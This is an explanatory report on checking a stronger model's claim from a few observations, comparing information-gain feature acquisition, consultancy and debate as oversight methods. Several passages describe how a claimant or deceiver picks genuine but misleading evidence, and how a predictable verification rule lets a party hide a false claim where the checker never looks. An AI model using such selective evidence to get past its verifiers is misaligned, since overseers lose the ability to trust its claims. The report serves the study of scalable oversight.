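# Choosing Evidence to Check a Model's Claim on a Small Query Budget: Information Gain, One-Sided Selection and Debate

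## The task: checking a claim from a few observations

Checking a claim on a small query budget means deciding whether an answer is right after looking at only a few pieces of the relevant evidence. The stronger party, the *claimant*, has examined the whole case and gives an answer. The weaker party, the *verifier*, must decide whether that answer is right. The number of pieces the verifier may look at in one case is its *query budget*. Because the budget does not cover the whole case, which pieces the verifier sees can matter as much as how many.

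Researchers in several fields have studied the problem under different names. In machine learning, *active feature acquisition* concerns how a classifier chooses its next measurement when each one uses up resources. Complexity theorists study *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. AI safety researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight, and its verifier is called a judge. The claimant is called the prover, the consultant or the first debater.

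AI safety researchers are interested in this task partly because checking everything takes too much work. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe a language model being trained to write legal contracts. To label one contract as good or bad, a person would have to confirm that every passage is correct, which is too much work for a single training label. In their other example, the model has learned from a dataset as large as the web, and the supervisor has time to look up only a few entries. A patient enough supervisor could still read everything in these cases. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) consider the harder case of systems that know things their supervisors do not, where selective use of evidence becomes more difficult to spot as the systems improve. This work is still at the research stage, and *Comprehension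 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Experiments on this subject need a stronger party and a weaker one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the stronger party information that the verifier cannot see and limiting how much of it gets through, so that experiments need not wait for machines that reason better than people. Extra knowledge then stands in for better reasoning, which makes small, exact experiments possible. However, a verifier that lacks observations would judge well if it saw the full case, while one that lacks reasoning power might not be able to follow it. Findings about the first kind of verifier presumably carry over to the second only where the missing reasoning can be split into pieces that the verifier can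 check one at a time.

### The parts of the problem

A case consists of d *features*, x₁ to x_d, and has a true answer y. A feature may be a pixel, a laboratory result, a sentence in a long story or an entry in a table. The claimant sees all d features and commits to an answer. A *selector* picks a set S of k features, and the verifier sees only their positions and values. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, write a classifier of this kind as a function f(S, x_S), which has to return an answer for any subset it may receive. They also let features use different amounts of a fixed budget per case. If all features use the same amount, the budget is just a limit of k features.

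The study *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* takes small images from ten classes, such as the ten handwritten digits, and cuts each into a grid of 36 cells. The verifier, a small neural network, sees 4 of the cells, with the other 32 set to zero, and has to name the class. In some versions it also sees which class the claimant has named. Each image has (36 × 35 × 34 × 33) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 58,905 possible selections of 4 cells. Many show little but background, some show the stroke that identifies the digit, and some may make one digit look like another.

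Suppose only one cell would expose a false claim. That cell is in 6,545 of the 58,905 possible selections, or one in nine, so a verifier that chooses a selection at random misses it eight times out of nine.

The evidence is always genuine, because the selector chooses what to show but cannot alter it. Irving and colleagues treat this as a precondition, since two parties cannot usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. Genuine evidence can still mislead. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that an agent held to true statements still chooses which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order. A selector showing image cells cannot frame them, but it still chooses which cells to show and in what order.

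### Four ways to choose the evidence

The simplest way to select observations is at random. Random selection is unbiased and no claimant can influence it, so the verifier can work out in advance how often it will catch an error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who wants to check whether a conference schedule has conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and she checks one of them at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however the model defending it responds. For a long schedule, 1/J is very small.

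The verifier can instead choose for itself, as in active feature acquisition. It looks at one feature, updates its estimate, then decides what to look at next or whether to stop. Aronsson and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an example where one feature indicates which of many others is relevant. A fixed list would have to include all of them, but a verifier that reads the indicator first needs only two features. However, the verifier must choose each feature before seeing its value, so it has to rely on its expectations about the part of the case it has not seen.

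The claimant does not have this limitation, and in *consultancy* it alone chooses the evidence. Michael and colleagues introduced the protocol with human participants. A person who has not read a story questions one expert who has, and sees only the short quotations that the expert reveals. The expert argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They intended this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model may learn to sound truthful to raters who cannot tell the difference. In the image version, the claimant picks the combination of a class and four cells that the verifier scores highest.

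*Debate* adds a second strong model, the *critic*, which also sees the whole case and is rewarded when the verifier doubts or rejects the claim. Claimant and critic take turns. With a budget of four cells, they may reveal two each or alternate one cell at a time, and each cell the critic reveals leaves one fewer for the claimant. If the two sides only reveal facts, the protocol is an *evidence-only debate*. Debates in natural language also contain statements, so the verifier must weigh rhetoric as well as evidence.

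How a verifier interprets the same four cells can depend on its training. A *frozen verifier* has learned to classify from randomly chosen cells and stays unchanged while others select evidence for it, so it treats a hand-picked cell as if it had been chosen at random. A *protocol-trained verifier* learns from the selections the protocol produces, so it can learn, for example, that a claimant shows only its best four cells. Designers of active feature acquisition systems have the same two options, since they can train the classifier beforehand on random subsets or train it together with the selection policy.

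### Opponents, deceivers and helpers

Selectors differ in what they can see and in what they gain. Besides the claimant and the critic, this report considers a helper and a deceiver. Both come from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), where the verifier is Arthur, the helper is Merlin and the deceiver is Morgana.

| Selector | Sees the whole case? | Gains when | Shares the verifier's interest |
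|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | Never | Has no interest |
| Verifier | No | Its own answer is right | Always |
| Helper (Merlin) | Yes | The verifier's answer is right | Always |
| Claimant | Yes | The verifier believes the claim | When the claim is true |
| Critic | Yes | The verifier doubts the claim | When the claim is false |
| Deceiver (Morgana) | Yes | The verifier names a wrong class | Never |

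The word "adversarial" can refer to the last row of this table or to the two rows above it, which are different arrangements. Morgana is the adversary of the verifier, Arthur. She picks features that will make him name the wrong class, and he doesn't know whether the selection he receives came from her or from Merlin. He may answer "don't know". A debate critic is the claimant's adversary, which helps the verifier when the claim is false and hurts the verifier when it is true. Irving and colleagues state that their intended debate contains "no adversary rewarded for fooling the human", and both of their debaters may even argue for the same answer. Experiments tend to blur the distinction because researchers often assign the false answer to one debater in advance, who must then both oppose the other debater and deceive the verifier. Irving and colleagues did this in their image game, and Michael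 and colleagues did it with their stories.

The claimant and the helper are also easy to confuse, since both usually appear as the party that knows the answer. Merlin succeeds only if Arthur gets the class right. The claimant in the image study names whatever class the verifier will score highest, and "is not trying to be right". If the true class is also the easiest one to support, the claimant behaves as Merlin would. They behave differently on images where some false class has four persuasive cells and the true class has none as good. A protocol that works with a helper may therefore fail with a claimant, and tests on easy images will not reveal the failure.

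### What an observation is worth

The usual measure of an observation's value is the amount of uncertainty it removes. Uncertainty about an answer Y is its *entropy*, measured in bits: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where the sum runs over the possible answers. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. Ten equally likely image classes have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

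The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after observing X. The *mutual information* between X and Y is I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). When the verifier has not yet observed X, this is the expected *information gain*.

A bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and claims that it is the two-headed one, and the verifier may see one toss. The verifier starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Tails comes up with probability 1/4 and refutes the claim, which leaves 0 bits. Heads comes up with probability 3/4 and raises the probability of the two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits. The average uncertainty after the toss is 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the toss reduces uncertainty by 0.311 bits on average.

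That figure assumes that nobody picked the toss. Suppose instead that the claimant has tossed the coin ten times and chooses one toss to show the verifier. All ten tosses are genuine, and the verifier still sees only one. Even a fair coin produces at least one head in ten tosses 1,023 times out of 1,024, so the claimant can almost always show a head, and the chosen toss gives the verifier about 0.0005 bits of information.

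A verifier calculates entropy from its own probabilities, and Aronsson and colleagues note that in practice these only approximate the true ones. So a verifier can bring its entropy down to nearly zero and still be wrong. Low uncertainty is a reason to stop looking, but how reliably it indicates a correct answer depends on how good the verifier's model of the case is.

### Accuracy, completeness and soundness

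The experiments measure two kinds of accuracy. *Verifier accuracy* is how often the verifier's decision is right, and *claim accuracy* is how often the answer the claimant commits to is right. The two can differ. The claimant may name the correct digit while the four visible cells lead the verifier to another one, or it may name a wrong digit and the verifier may still decide correctly. If the verifier always repeated the claim, the two would be equal even though it had checked nothing. The image study uses claim accuracy, which it calls selection accuracy, as its main measure because people would use the claimant's answer after training. Verifier accuracy is more relevant to someone who has a single answer and must decide whether to rely on it.

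Neither figure distinguishes wrongly accepting a false claim from wrongly refusing a true one. The theory of interactive proofs does this with two terms, *completeness* and *soundness*. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a verifier as complete if some honest prover convinces it of the correct answer on every input. The verifier is sound, with error s, if no prover can convince it of an incorrect answer with probability greater than s on any input. Either is trivial to achieve alone. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound. Zhang and colleagues relax completeness because human reviewers make mistakes. They ask that a review accept a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ and a false claim with probability at most δ.

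Wäldchen and colleagues measure completeness as the share of test images that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. They measure soundness as the share on which Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class, including those where he answers "don't know". This measured soundness is weaker than the soundness in the definition, because it is an average over a test set against one particular deceiver. A more skilful Morgana might lower it.

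### Average reliability and resistance to a deceiver

Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question, receives the answer 42, and must decide whether to believe it. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. But that score is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the model answered Bob's question correctly.

Averages can also rank methods in the wrong order, as in an example from Wäldchen and colleagues. Arthur has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin shows him a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur learns the code and classifies every picture correctly, even though a patch of sea has zero mutual information with the class in the original pictures. Morgana can then fool him by showing him sky from a boat picture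 or sea from an island picture. If every picture contains both, she can do this every time, so a method with perfect accuracy has a soundness of zero.

Another Arthur ignores sea and sky. He answers only when he sees a hull or a palm tree, and otherwise says that he does not know. If hulls occur only in boat pictures and palm trees only in island pictures, Morgana has nothing to show that would fool him. But if Merlin can fit a hull or a palm tree into the budget for only four pictures in five, accuracy falls to 80%. This Arthur is therefore sounder than the one who uses the code, though less accurate on average.

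The ranking a user should care about depends on whether anything is searching for the verifier's mistakes. When the evidence is picked at random, mistakes occur at their ordinary rate and the average describes them well. A claimant rewarded for being believed can search 58,905 selections for each image, and a selection that fools the verifier earns it the same reward as one that informs the verifier. If misleading selections exist, a claimant with enough computing power will find them, even if a random draw rarely would.

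## The verifier chooses its own queries by information gain

A claimant that picks the evidence can search every possible selection for one that misleads the verifier. The verifier can prevent this by picking the features itself. Active feature acquisition is the best-developed method for doing so. Each round, it first scores every feature the verifier has not yet seen.

### One round of the loop

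The verifier's belief consists of two distributions. The first, p(y | x_S), gives the probability of each answer y given the features S seen so far. The second, p(x_a | x_S), predicts the value of each unseen feature a from those same features. Before the first query, S is empty, and both distributions reflect only the training data.

To score a feature, the verifier computes its information gain given everything it has already seen. The name for this quantity is *conditional mutual information*:

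I(Y; X_a | x_S) = H(Y | x_S) − E[H(Y | x_S, X_a)]

Here E averages over the values the verifier expects feature a to take. If some features use more of the budget than others, the verifier divides the score by c_a, the amount of budget feature a uses, and picks the feature with the most bits per unit of budget. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to every one-step method it tests.

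Suppose a verifier has narrowed an image down to a 3 or an 8, with equal probability. A cell on the left edge contains ink in 90% of eights and 20% of threes, so the verifier expects ink there with probability 0.55. Seeing ink would raise the probability of an 8 to 82%, and seeing an empty cell would lower it to 11%. On average, checking the cell reduces the verifier's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.60 bits, an information gain of 0.40 bits. A cell in the middle that contains ink in 95% of eights and 95% of threes has zero information gain, because checking it would leave the probabilities unchanged.

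After the look, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

p(y | x_S, x_a) = p(x_a | x_S, y) p(y | x_S) / p(x_a | x_S)

The verifier then has to score the remaining features again, because a cell next to the one it has just seen may now provide much less information if the same stroke crosses both.

When the verifier stops depends on the kind of budget. Under a *hard budget* B, it keeps acquiring features until the next one would take the total cost over B. Under a *soft budget*, it aims to minimise the expected prediction loss plus α times the total cost. In practice, most one-step methods stop once no unseen feature scores more than α per unit of cost. As Aronsson and colleagues note, a soft budget lets the verifier spend more on difficult cases, but a good value of α is hard to guess. A reviewer who may open four files per claim has a hard budget, while one who has an afternoon for a hundred claims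 has something closer to a soft budget.

### Experimental design with the label as the unknown

Statisticians had this rule long before machine learning did. *EDDI* (Ma, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2018) traces it to *Bayesian experimental design*. Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that a scientist should choose the experiment with the highest expected Shannon information, and José Bernardo extended the idea in 1979 to experiments that serve a particular decision. In feature acquisition, the experiment is observing one feature, and the unknown quantity is the label of the case. Ma and colleagues define the reward for an observation as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief after the observation and the belief before it. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its average over the possible results is the conditional mutual information.

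A scientist can usually repeat an experiment to average out the noise, but a verifier that looks at the same pixel twice learns nothing the second time. Theorems about long runs of repeated experiments are therefore of little use for a budget of four cells.

### Estimating the score

The formula needs probabilities for every set of features the verifier might have seen. If each of the 36 cells in the image study were simply black or white, it could be in one of three states (black, white or unseen), which gives 3³⁶ combinations, or about 150 million billion. No training set covers them all, so a neural network has to generalise from the combinations in its training data.

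EDDI does this with a *generative model*, which predicts what the unseen features look like. It builds on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a case into a few hidden variables z and reconstructs the case from them. An ordinary autoencoder needs the full case as input, so Ma and colleagues pair each observed value with a code for its position, pass every pair through the same small network, and add the outputs or take their maximum. The model can then take any number of features in any order. To score an unseen feature, EDDI samples z given the observed features, generates a plausible value for the unseen one from z, and measures how much that value would shift the belief. It measures this shift by comparing distributions of z, for which a formula is often available, and averages over many samples.

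Choosing queries by information gain helped in most of their tests. They ranked twelve combinations of model and selection rule across six standard datasets, with lower ranks better. With the best-performing version of the autoencoder, information gain had an average rank of 5.08 and random choice 7.77. However, using the same order of features for every case had an average rank of 5.20, so nearly all of the improvement over random choice came from knowing which features are useful in general rather than from adapting to each case.

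A verifier that scores features with a poor model can do worse than one that picks them at random. This happened on their hospital data, where the task was to predict which of 21,139 intensive-care patients would die. When the autoencoder filled in missing values with zeros, selection by information gain ranked 8.83, behind random choice at 7.97. With better autoencoders, it ranked ahead of random choice again.

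*Discriminative* methods estimate a feature's information gain from a predictor's loss, without modelling the features. If the predictor's probabilities are right, its expected logarithmic loss equals the entropy of the answer, so the average fall in loss from revealing one more feature is that feature's conditional mutual information with the answer. DIME, from *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), trains a second network by regression to predict this fall. The training cases are complete and labelled, so the training program can reveal a feature and record how much the predictor's loss falls. The paper proves that a perfectly trained network outputs the exact conditional mutual information.

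GDFS, from *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), uses a network that selects the next feature directly, without computing the score. The network is trained to make choices that lower the predictor's loss one step later. At the optimum, it picks the same feature as the explicit rule, in a single pass. But without a score, the verifier can't determine when the remaining features are no longer worth querying, so Schütz and colleagues had to use the entropy of the current prediction to decide when to stop GDFS in the soft-budget tests.

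The GDFS and DIME papers both report that discriminative estimates work better than generative ones. Schütz and colleagues found only a small gap in AFABench, and suggest that their tuning of EDDI's autoencoder or their choice of datasets may explain the difference from the earlier results. They used a separately trained classifier to make the predictions. EDDI's own classifier consistently did worse, both at predicting and at judging which features were informative.

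### Checking a claim is a smaller task than naming the class

All of these methods score a feature by what it reveals about the class. A verifier checking a claim only needs to know whether the claim is true, and a different query can be best for that.

With four equally likely classes, the uncertainty about the class is 2 bits. The claim "class 1" is true with probability 1/4, so the uncertainty about the claim is 0.81 bits. The verifier can make only one of two queries. The first separates classes {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and the second separates class 1 from the rest.

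| Query | Bits about the class | Bits about the claim | Wrong verdicts on the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} or {3, 4}? | 1.00 | 0.31 | 25% |
| {1} or {2, 3, 4}? | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0% |

The first query halves the list of classes. With probability 1/2 the result is {3, 4} and the claim is false. Otherwise classes 1 and 2 remain, equally likely, so the claim has a 1/2 chance of being true. The average remaining uncertainty about the claim is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits, a gain of 0.31 bits. The second query settles the claim whatever the result. If the claim is false, this query leaves open which of the other three classes is right, but checking the claim doesn't require that information. A rule that maximises information about the class picks the first query, even though the second is better for checking the claim.

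The last column shows a further problem. Before any query, the verifier's best verdict is "false", which is wrong one time in four. After the first query, the verifier is still wrong one time in four, because in half of the cases "true" and "false" are equally likely. The query provides 0.31 bits of information about the claim but doesn't improve accuracy. That information is useful only if the verifier can make another query.

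The two scores conflict less as the claim becomes more credible. Suppose the claimant's record leads the verifier to assign probability p to "class 1" and divide the rest evenly among the other classes. When p is above 0.4, the query that isolates class 1 also gives more information about the class. At p = 0.9 it gives 0.47 bits, compared with 0.35 for the other query. So a verifier that treats a fairly reliable claimant's answer as evidence will often choose the right query even with a score designed for classification. The scores differ most when the claimant is unreliable or the verifier ignores the claim.

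*Sequential Experiment Design for Hypothesis Verification* (2018) similarly divides an investigation into two phases. In the exploration phase, the investigator runs experiments until one hypothesis looks moderately likely. In the verification phase, it picks the experiments that raise confidence in that hypothesis fastest. If it needs to be very sure, most of the effort goes into verification. A claimant in effect does the exploration and hands the verifier a hypothesis to test. The statistician Herman Chernoff's older framework fits the verifier's task even more closely. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes it as a problem with finitely many possible states, split into two groups. The investigator chooses experiments one by one until it can say which group contains the true state, and confusing two states in the same group is not an error.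 In the verifier's task, one group contains class 1 and the other contains classes 2, 3 and 4.

Switching the target is easy for some methods. A verifier with good class probabilities can add up the probabilities of all classes that contradict the claim, then compute entropy over two outcomes, the claim being true or false. EDDI accepts any target variable. GDFS would need retraining with the claim as an additional input, because its network was trained for only one target.

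Even for classification, lower entropy doesn't always mean a more accurate guess. Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare two beliefs over three classes in *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition*. The first, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, has an entropy of 1 bit, and its best guess is right 50% of the time. The second, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, has a higher entropy of 1.18 bits, but its best guess is right 70% of the time. A query can score well on information gain by ruling out an unlikely class, even if the two most likely classes remain equally likely.

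### When choosing one step at a time is good enough

The rule is *greedy*, or *myopic*, because it picks the best next feature as if the verifier would look at no more features after it. Planning the whole sequence would be better, but the number of possible plans grows far too quickly to search them all.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give conditions under which greedy choice is provably close to the best plan. Let f be the value of a set of observations, and let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected increase in f from observing e after the results ψ. The function f is *adaptive monotone* if Δ is never negative. It is *adaptive submodular* if Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ, which means that an observation's expected gain never grows as the verifier collects more results. If both conditions hold, k greedily chosen observations achieve on average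 at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value that the best adaptive plan achieves with k observations.

At each step, the k queries in the best plan would together close the gap between the value the greedy verifier has reached and the value of that plan. Making a query later never increases its value, so the best single query available now closes at least 1/k of the gap on average. After k queries, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e.

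The theorem also covers verifiers that choose imperfectly. If every chosen feature's score is within a factor α of the best available, ℓ greedy looks achieve at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/(αk)) of the value of the best plan with k looks. Doubling the number of looks (ℓ = 2k, α = 1) raises the guarantee to 86%, and always choosing features with half the best score (ℓ = k, α = 2) lowers it to 39%. A version of the guarantee holds when features use different amounts of the query budget, if the verifier maximises value per unit of budget.

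Golovin and Krause show that the theorem applies when f is the total probability of the hypotheses that the observations have ruled out. Information gain is not adaptive submodular in general, so the theorem does not always apply to it. *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?* (Li, Bouma and Dhali, 2026) gives the standard counterexample, in which the answer is whether two fair, independent bits differ. Either bit alone gives no information about the answer, so a greedy verifier has no reason to look at either. Once the verifier has seen one, the value of the other rises from 0 to 1 bit of information, which violates adaptive submodularity.

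Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Information Maximization*, studied the greedy information-gain rule with noisy observations. They obtain a guarantee whose strength depends on how well the test results can be distinguished despite the noise. If the results are too hard to distinguish, the greedy rule fails to select informative tests. Without a condition of this sort, more sophisticated planning isn't reliable either. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunting" problems in which groups of items jointly encode the location of a prize. Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a small constant fraction of the best plan's value on these problems.

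How much a greedy verifier loses depends on the budget as well as on the data. Norcliffe and colleagues analyse a version of the earlier indicator example in which the indicator identifies which of d binary features is the answer. The best plan takes two looks, first at the indicator and then at the feature it identifies. The indicator alone gives no information about the answer, so the greedy rule starts with one of the d features, then typically reads the indicator, and then usually needs a third look. On average it takes 3 − 1/d looks, which is less than one extra look. But if the budget is exactly two looks, d is 10, and the bits are fair and independent, the best plan is always right and the greedy verifier is right 55% of the time, because it starts with the right feature one time in ten and otherwise has to guess.

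### A dataset where the loss keeps growing

Schütz and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, CUBE-NM, in which the loss from greedy choice has no upper limit. Each case belongs to one of eight equally likely classes and contains n blocks of ten features. In the one active block, the features take the values 0, 0.5 or 1 in a pattern that identifies the class. Every feature in the other blocks equals 0.5. An additional feature, the context, identifies the active block. The context is independent of the class, so its initial score is zero.

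Within the active block, the best plan needs 2.25 looks on average. It starts with feature 7. A value of 1 identifies class 5, and a value of 0 leaves classes 6 and 7, which take one more look to separate. A value of 0.5 leaves five classes. Looking at feature 2 then identifies two of them, and one more look separates the other three. The average is 1 + 2/8 × 1 + 5/8 × (1 + 3/5) = 2.25. With two or more blocks, reading the context first adds one look, raising the average to 3.25 however many blocks there are.

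The greedy verifier never looks at the context, because some feature in a block always scores higher. It picks a position that is informative in an active block and tests it in one block after another. A value other than 0.5 shows that the block is active. With probability p, the active block has such a value at this position, and the search takes (n + 1)/2 looks on average. Otherwise, the verifier has to test all n blocks to find out that it doesn't. At the first position, p is 3/8. With five blocks, this first search takes 3/8 × 3 + 5/8 × 5 = 4.25 looks on average, more than the best plan needs for the entire case. Further searches follow at other positions. The total averages (23n + 15)/16 or (29n + 11)/16 looks, depending on which of several equally good positions the verifier starts with. The two are equally likely, so the overall average is 13(2n + 1)/16.

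| Blocks (n) | Greedy, average looks | Best plan, average looks | Greedy, worst case | Best plan, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 3.25 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 17.06 | 3.25 | 30 | 4 |

A verifier with a budget of four looks could therefore settle every case in this dataset by reading the context first. If it follows information gain, it will often use up its budget before identifying which block to read. Documents can have the same structure. A table of contents or a definitions clause contains no evidence about whether a contract is sound, but it shows where to look for it.

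### What AFABench measured

Schütz and colleagues tested how often the failure that CUBE-NM shows can occur does occur across a benchmark of thirteen datasets, counting variants. These include handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographs in ten classes, records of diabetes, kidney disease and intensive care, an HIV drug trial (ACTG175), bank marketing data and measurements from a particle detector (MiniBooNE). In the main comparison, every method used the same frozen verifier as its classifier, so differences in accuracy reflect which features each method selected.

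Besides the three one-step methods, they tested two kinds of planner. *Reinforcement learning* methods (JAFA, OL and ODIN) learn by trial and error from rewards. JAFA is rewarded for a good prediction only at the end of a sequence of looks, while OL and ODIN are rewarded after every look. AACO, the second kind, works without this training. It finds the training cases most similar to what it has seen so far, uses them to estimate how well different sets of further features would predict the answer, and looks at one feature from the best set. For comparison, two static methods used the same list of features for every case.

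| Way of choosing | Did well | Did less well |
|---|---|---|
| One-step information gain (EDDI, GDFS, DIME) | Most tabular datasets, under both budgets, with short training | CUBE-NM, and behind AACO on ACTG175 and Fashion-MNIST under a soft budget |
| Lookahead over sets (AACO) | ACTG175, Fashion-MNIST and CUBE-NM under a soft budget | Slow to run on each new case |
| Reinforcement learning (JAFA, OL, ODIN) | OL on CUBE-NM under small hard budgets, JAFA on PhysioNet (intensive care) | Training often unstable, with results that varied between runs |
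| One fixed list | Diabetes, bank marketing and PhysioNet under a hard budget | ACTG175, CUBE and Fashion-MNIST |

Planning ahead helped less under a hard budget than under a soft one. Schütz and colleagues suggest two reasons. If the best plan needs more than B features for some cases, a hard budget stops it early. If B is large enough for those cases, the greedy methods can acquire enough features to catch up.

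Methods that could plan ahead did not always find the best plan, even when they improved on greedy choice. With five blocks in CUBE-NM, only OL learned to read the context regularly, and it did not always do so first. JAFA, also trained by reinforcement learning, never read the context. Neither did AACO, though it still beat the one-step methods. GDFS sometimes read the context, which a perfectly trained version should not have done. Schütz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so proofs about a network at its optimum may not describe the network that training produces.

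Some methods also handled feature costs badly. In one variant, the last ten features duplicated the first ten at twice the cost, so there was never a reason to pick them. Schütz and colleagues plotted the choices of four methods, and only OL avoided the duplicates at every budget.

The one-step rule is therefore a reasonable default for many real datasets, and a fixed checklist is sometimes as good. This is less reassuring for a verifier than for a doctor choosing blood tests, because the benchmark measures average classification performance on ordinary cases and none of its tasks involves checking a claim.

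### Looking further ahead

Work from 2026 distinguishes two reasons a feature can be worth more than its one-step score. It may be informative only in combination with another feature, which researchers call *synergy*, or it may help determine which feature to query next.

Li and colleagues tested synergy with SynAFA, a method that scores pairs of unseen features as well as single ones. If a pair scores best after accounting for how much of the budget each option uses, SynAFA observes the feature in that pair that is more informative on its own. In a synthetic test, they hid a pair of features that used 1 and 5 units of the budget, and varied how far the answer depended on whether the two differed. With a budget of 8, enough for both, SynAFA's average lead over three other methods rose from 0.7 to 7.7 percentage points as the dependence became complete. With budgets of 3 and 5, it fell more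 than 5 points behind because it started on pairs it could not complete within the budget. At a budget of 5, it usually observed only the 5-unit feature, which was useless without the other. Once Li and colleagues blocked pairs that did not fit the remaining budget, SynAFA went from trailing to leading by about 6 points.

The real data gave synergy much less support. In the intensive-care records, the most synergistic pair of measurements had a synergy of only 0.0127 bits. SynAFA beat most other methods there with five looks, but it did just as well with the pair scores switched off. On the particle data, it was significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons.

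Feng, Li and Li (2026) tested planning more directly in *BRiG-AFA*. They first train a network to predict the classifier's loss after one more look. A second network predicts the final loss with two looks left, assuming that the first network chooses the last one, and so on backwards through the budget. Using the first network at every step gives the same method without planning. Compared with this, planning raised accuracy from 64.1% to 69.0% with two looks on a small synthetic task with a context feature. (The task is also called CUBE-NM, but it has only 12 features and differs from the one in AFABench.) On Fashion-MNIST with 20 candidate pixels and four looks, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 49.8%. On the particle data, planning lowered accuracy slightly with two and four looks and raised it slightly with eight and sixteen.

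The Fashion-MNIST result is the closest of these to the image study's four cells out of 36, and it suggests that on images, planning matters most when the budget is tight. Averaged over five budgets on this dataset, the one-step network reached 52.6%, barely above random selection at 52.4%, while a fixed ranking by mutual information reached 50.8%. Feng and colleagues did not run EDDI, GDFS, DIME or AACO, so a better one-step method might have beaten random selection by more. Still, a verifier should test whether choosing by a learned score beats drawing features at random on its own kind of case, rather than assume that it does.

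### Cases that somebody chose

These results all assume that nobody picked the case or its features to fool the verifier. Aronsson and colleagues state the usual condition, which is that the training cases and later cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A claimant who chooses which claims to make, or who produced the work under review, can break this condition without forging anything.

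Even when the claimant has a stake in the result, Bayes' rule needs no correction for how the verifier chose its queries. The verifier picks each feature from what it has already seen, before it knows the value, so the choice itself adds no information about the case. Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-To-Measure*, need a similar condition for their training data, which contain only the measurements that someone chose to take. In chest-pain patients, for example, doctors order laboratory tests before scans, so the records contain scans mainly for patients whose first results called for one. Kobayashi and colleagues show that the scores can still be estimated correctly if three conditions hold. The decision to measure a feature may depend on values already on record but not on the value of the feature itself, measuring it must not affect the answer, and every feature must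 have some chance of being measured. A claimant who inspects a value before deciding whether to show it deliberately violates the first condition. A doctor can also violate it by accident if she orders a scan because of something she noticed but did not write down.

Golovin and Krause's guarantee is more sensitive to errors in the verifier's probabilities. With a wrong prior, it still holds in weaker form if the verifier's probability for every possible case is within fixed factors of the true one. If each probability is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value, α is 1.5 and the guarantee falls from 63% to 49%. But if a claimant regularly brings cases that the verifier considers almost impossible, α has no useful upper bound and the guarantee disappears.

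Some researchers have studied acquisition under changed conditions. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023) considers a model moved to a hospital where doctors order tests differently, and notes that its methods can estimate the effect if the new hospital's policy is known. *Towards Robust Active Feature Acquisition* (2021) has the verifier judge, from the acquired features alone, whether a case is unlike the training data. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (2024) uses such a detector during training to supply part of the acquisition agent's reward. These methods address cases that are unusual by accident. The 2021 paper states that its detector offers no guarantee against an adversary, who can alter the features the verifier does not look at, and that it is an open question whether an adversarially robust method exists.

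A verifier that always queries the highest-scoring features can be exploited because its choices are predictable. Given the same case, it looks at the same features every time, and anyone who can run its selection rule knows in advance which ones. For example, a contractor who knows which clauses the reviewer's software will open can put the damaging term in another clause. The contract then passes because every clause the reviewer reads is genuine.

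In the image example, one cell out of 36 would expose a false claim. Four randomly chosen cells include that cell one time in nine. If the verifier chooses all four by a known rule, the claimant can pick a case where the rule always misses the exposing cell. A verifier that chooses three cells by information gain and the fourth at random from the remaining 33 would catch such a claim only one time in 33, but the claimant cannot reduce that rate to zero by learning the rule.

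## How to read evidence that an interested party chose

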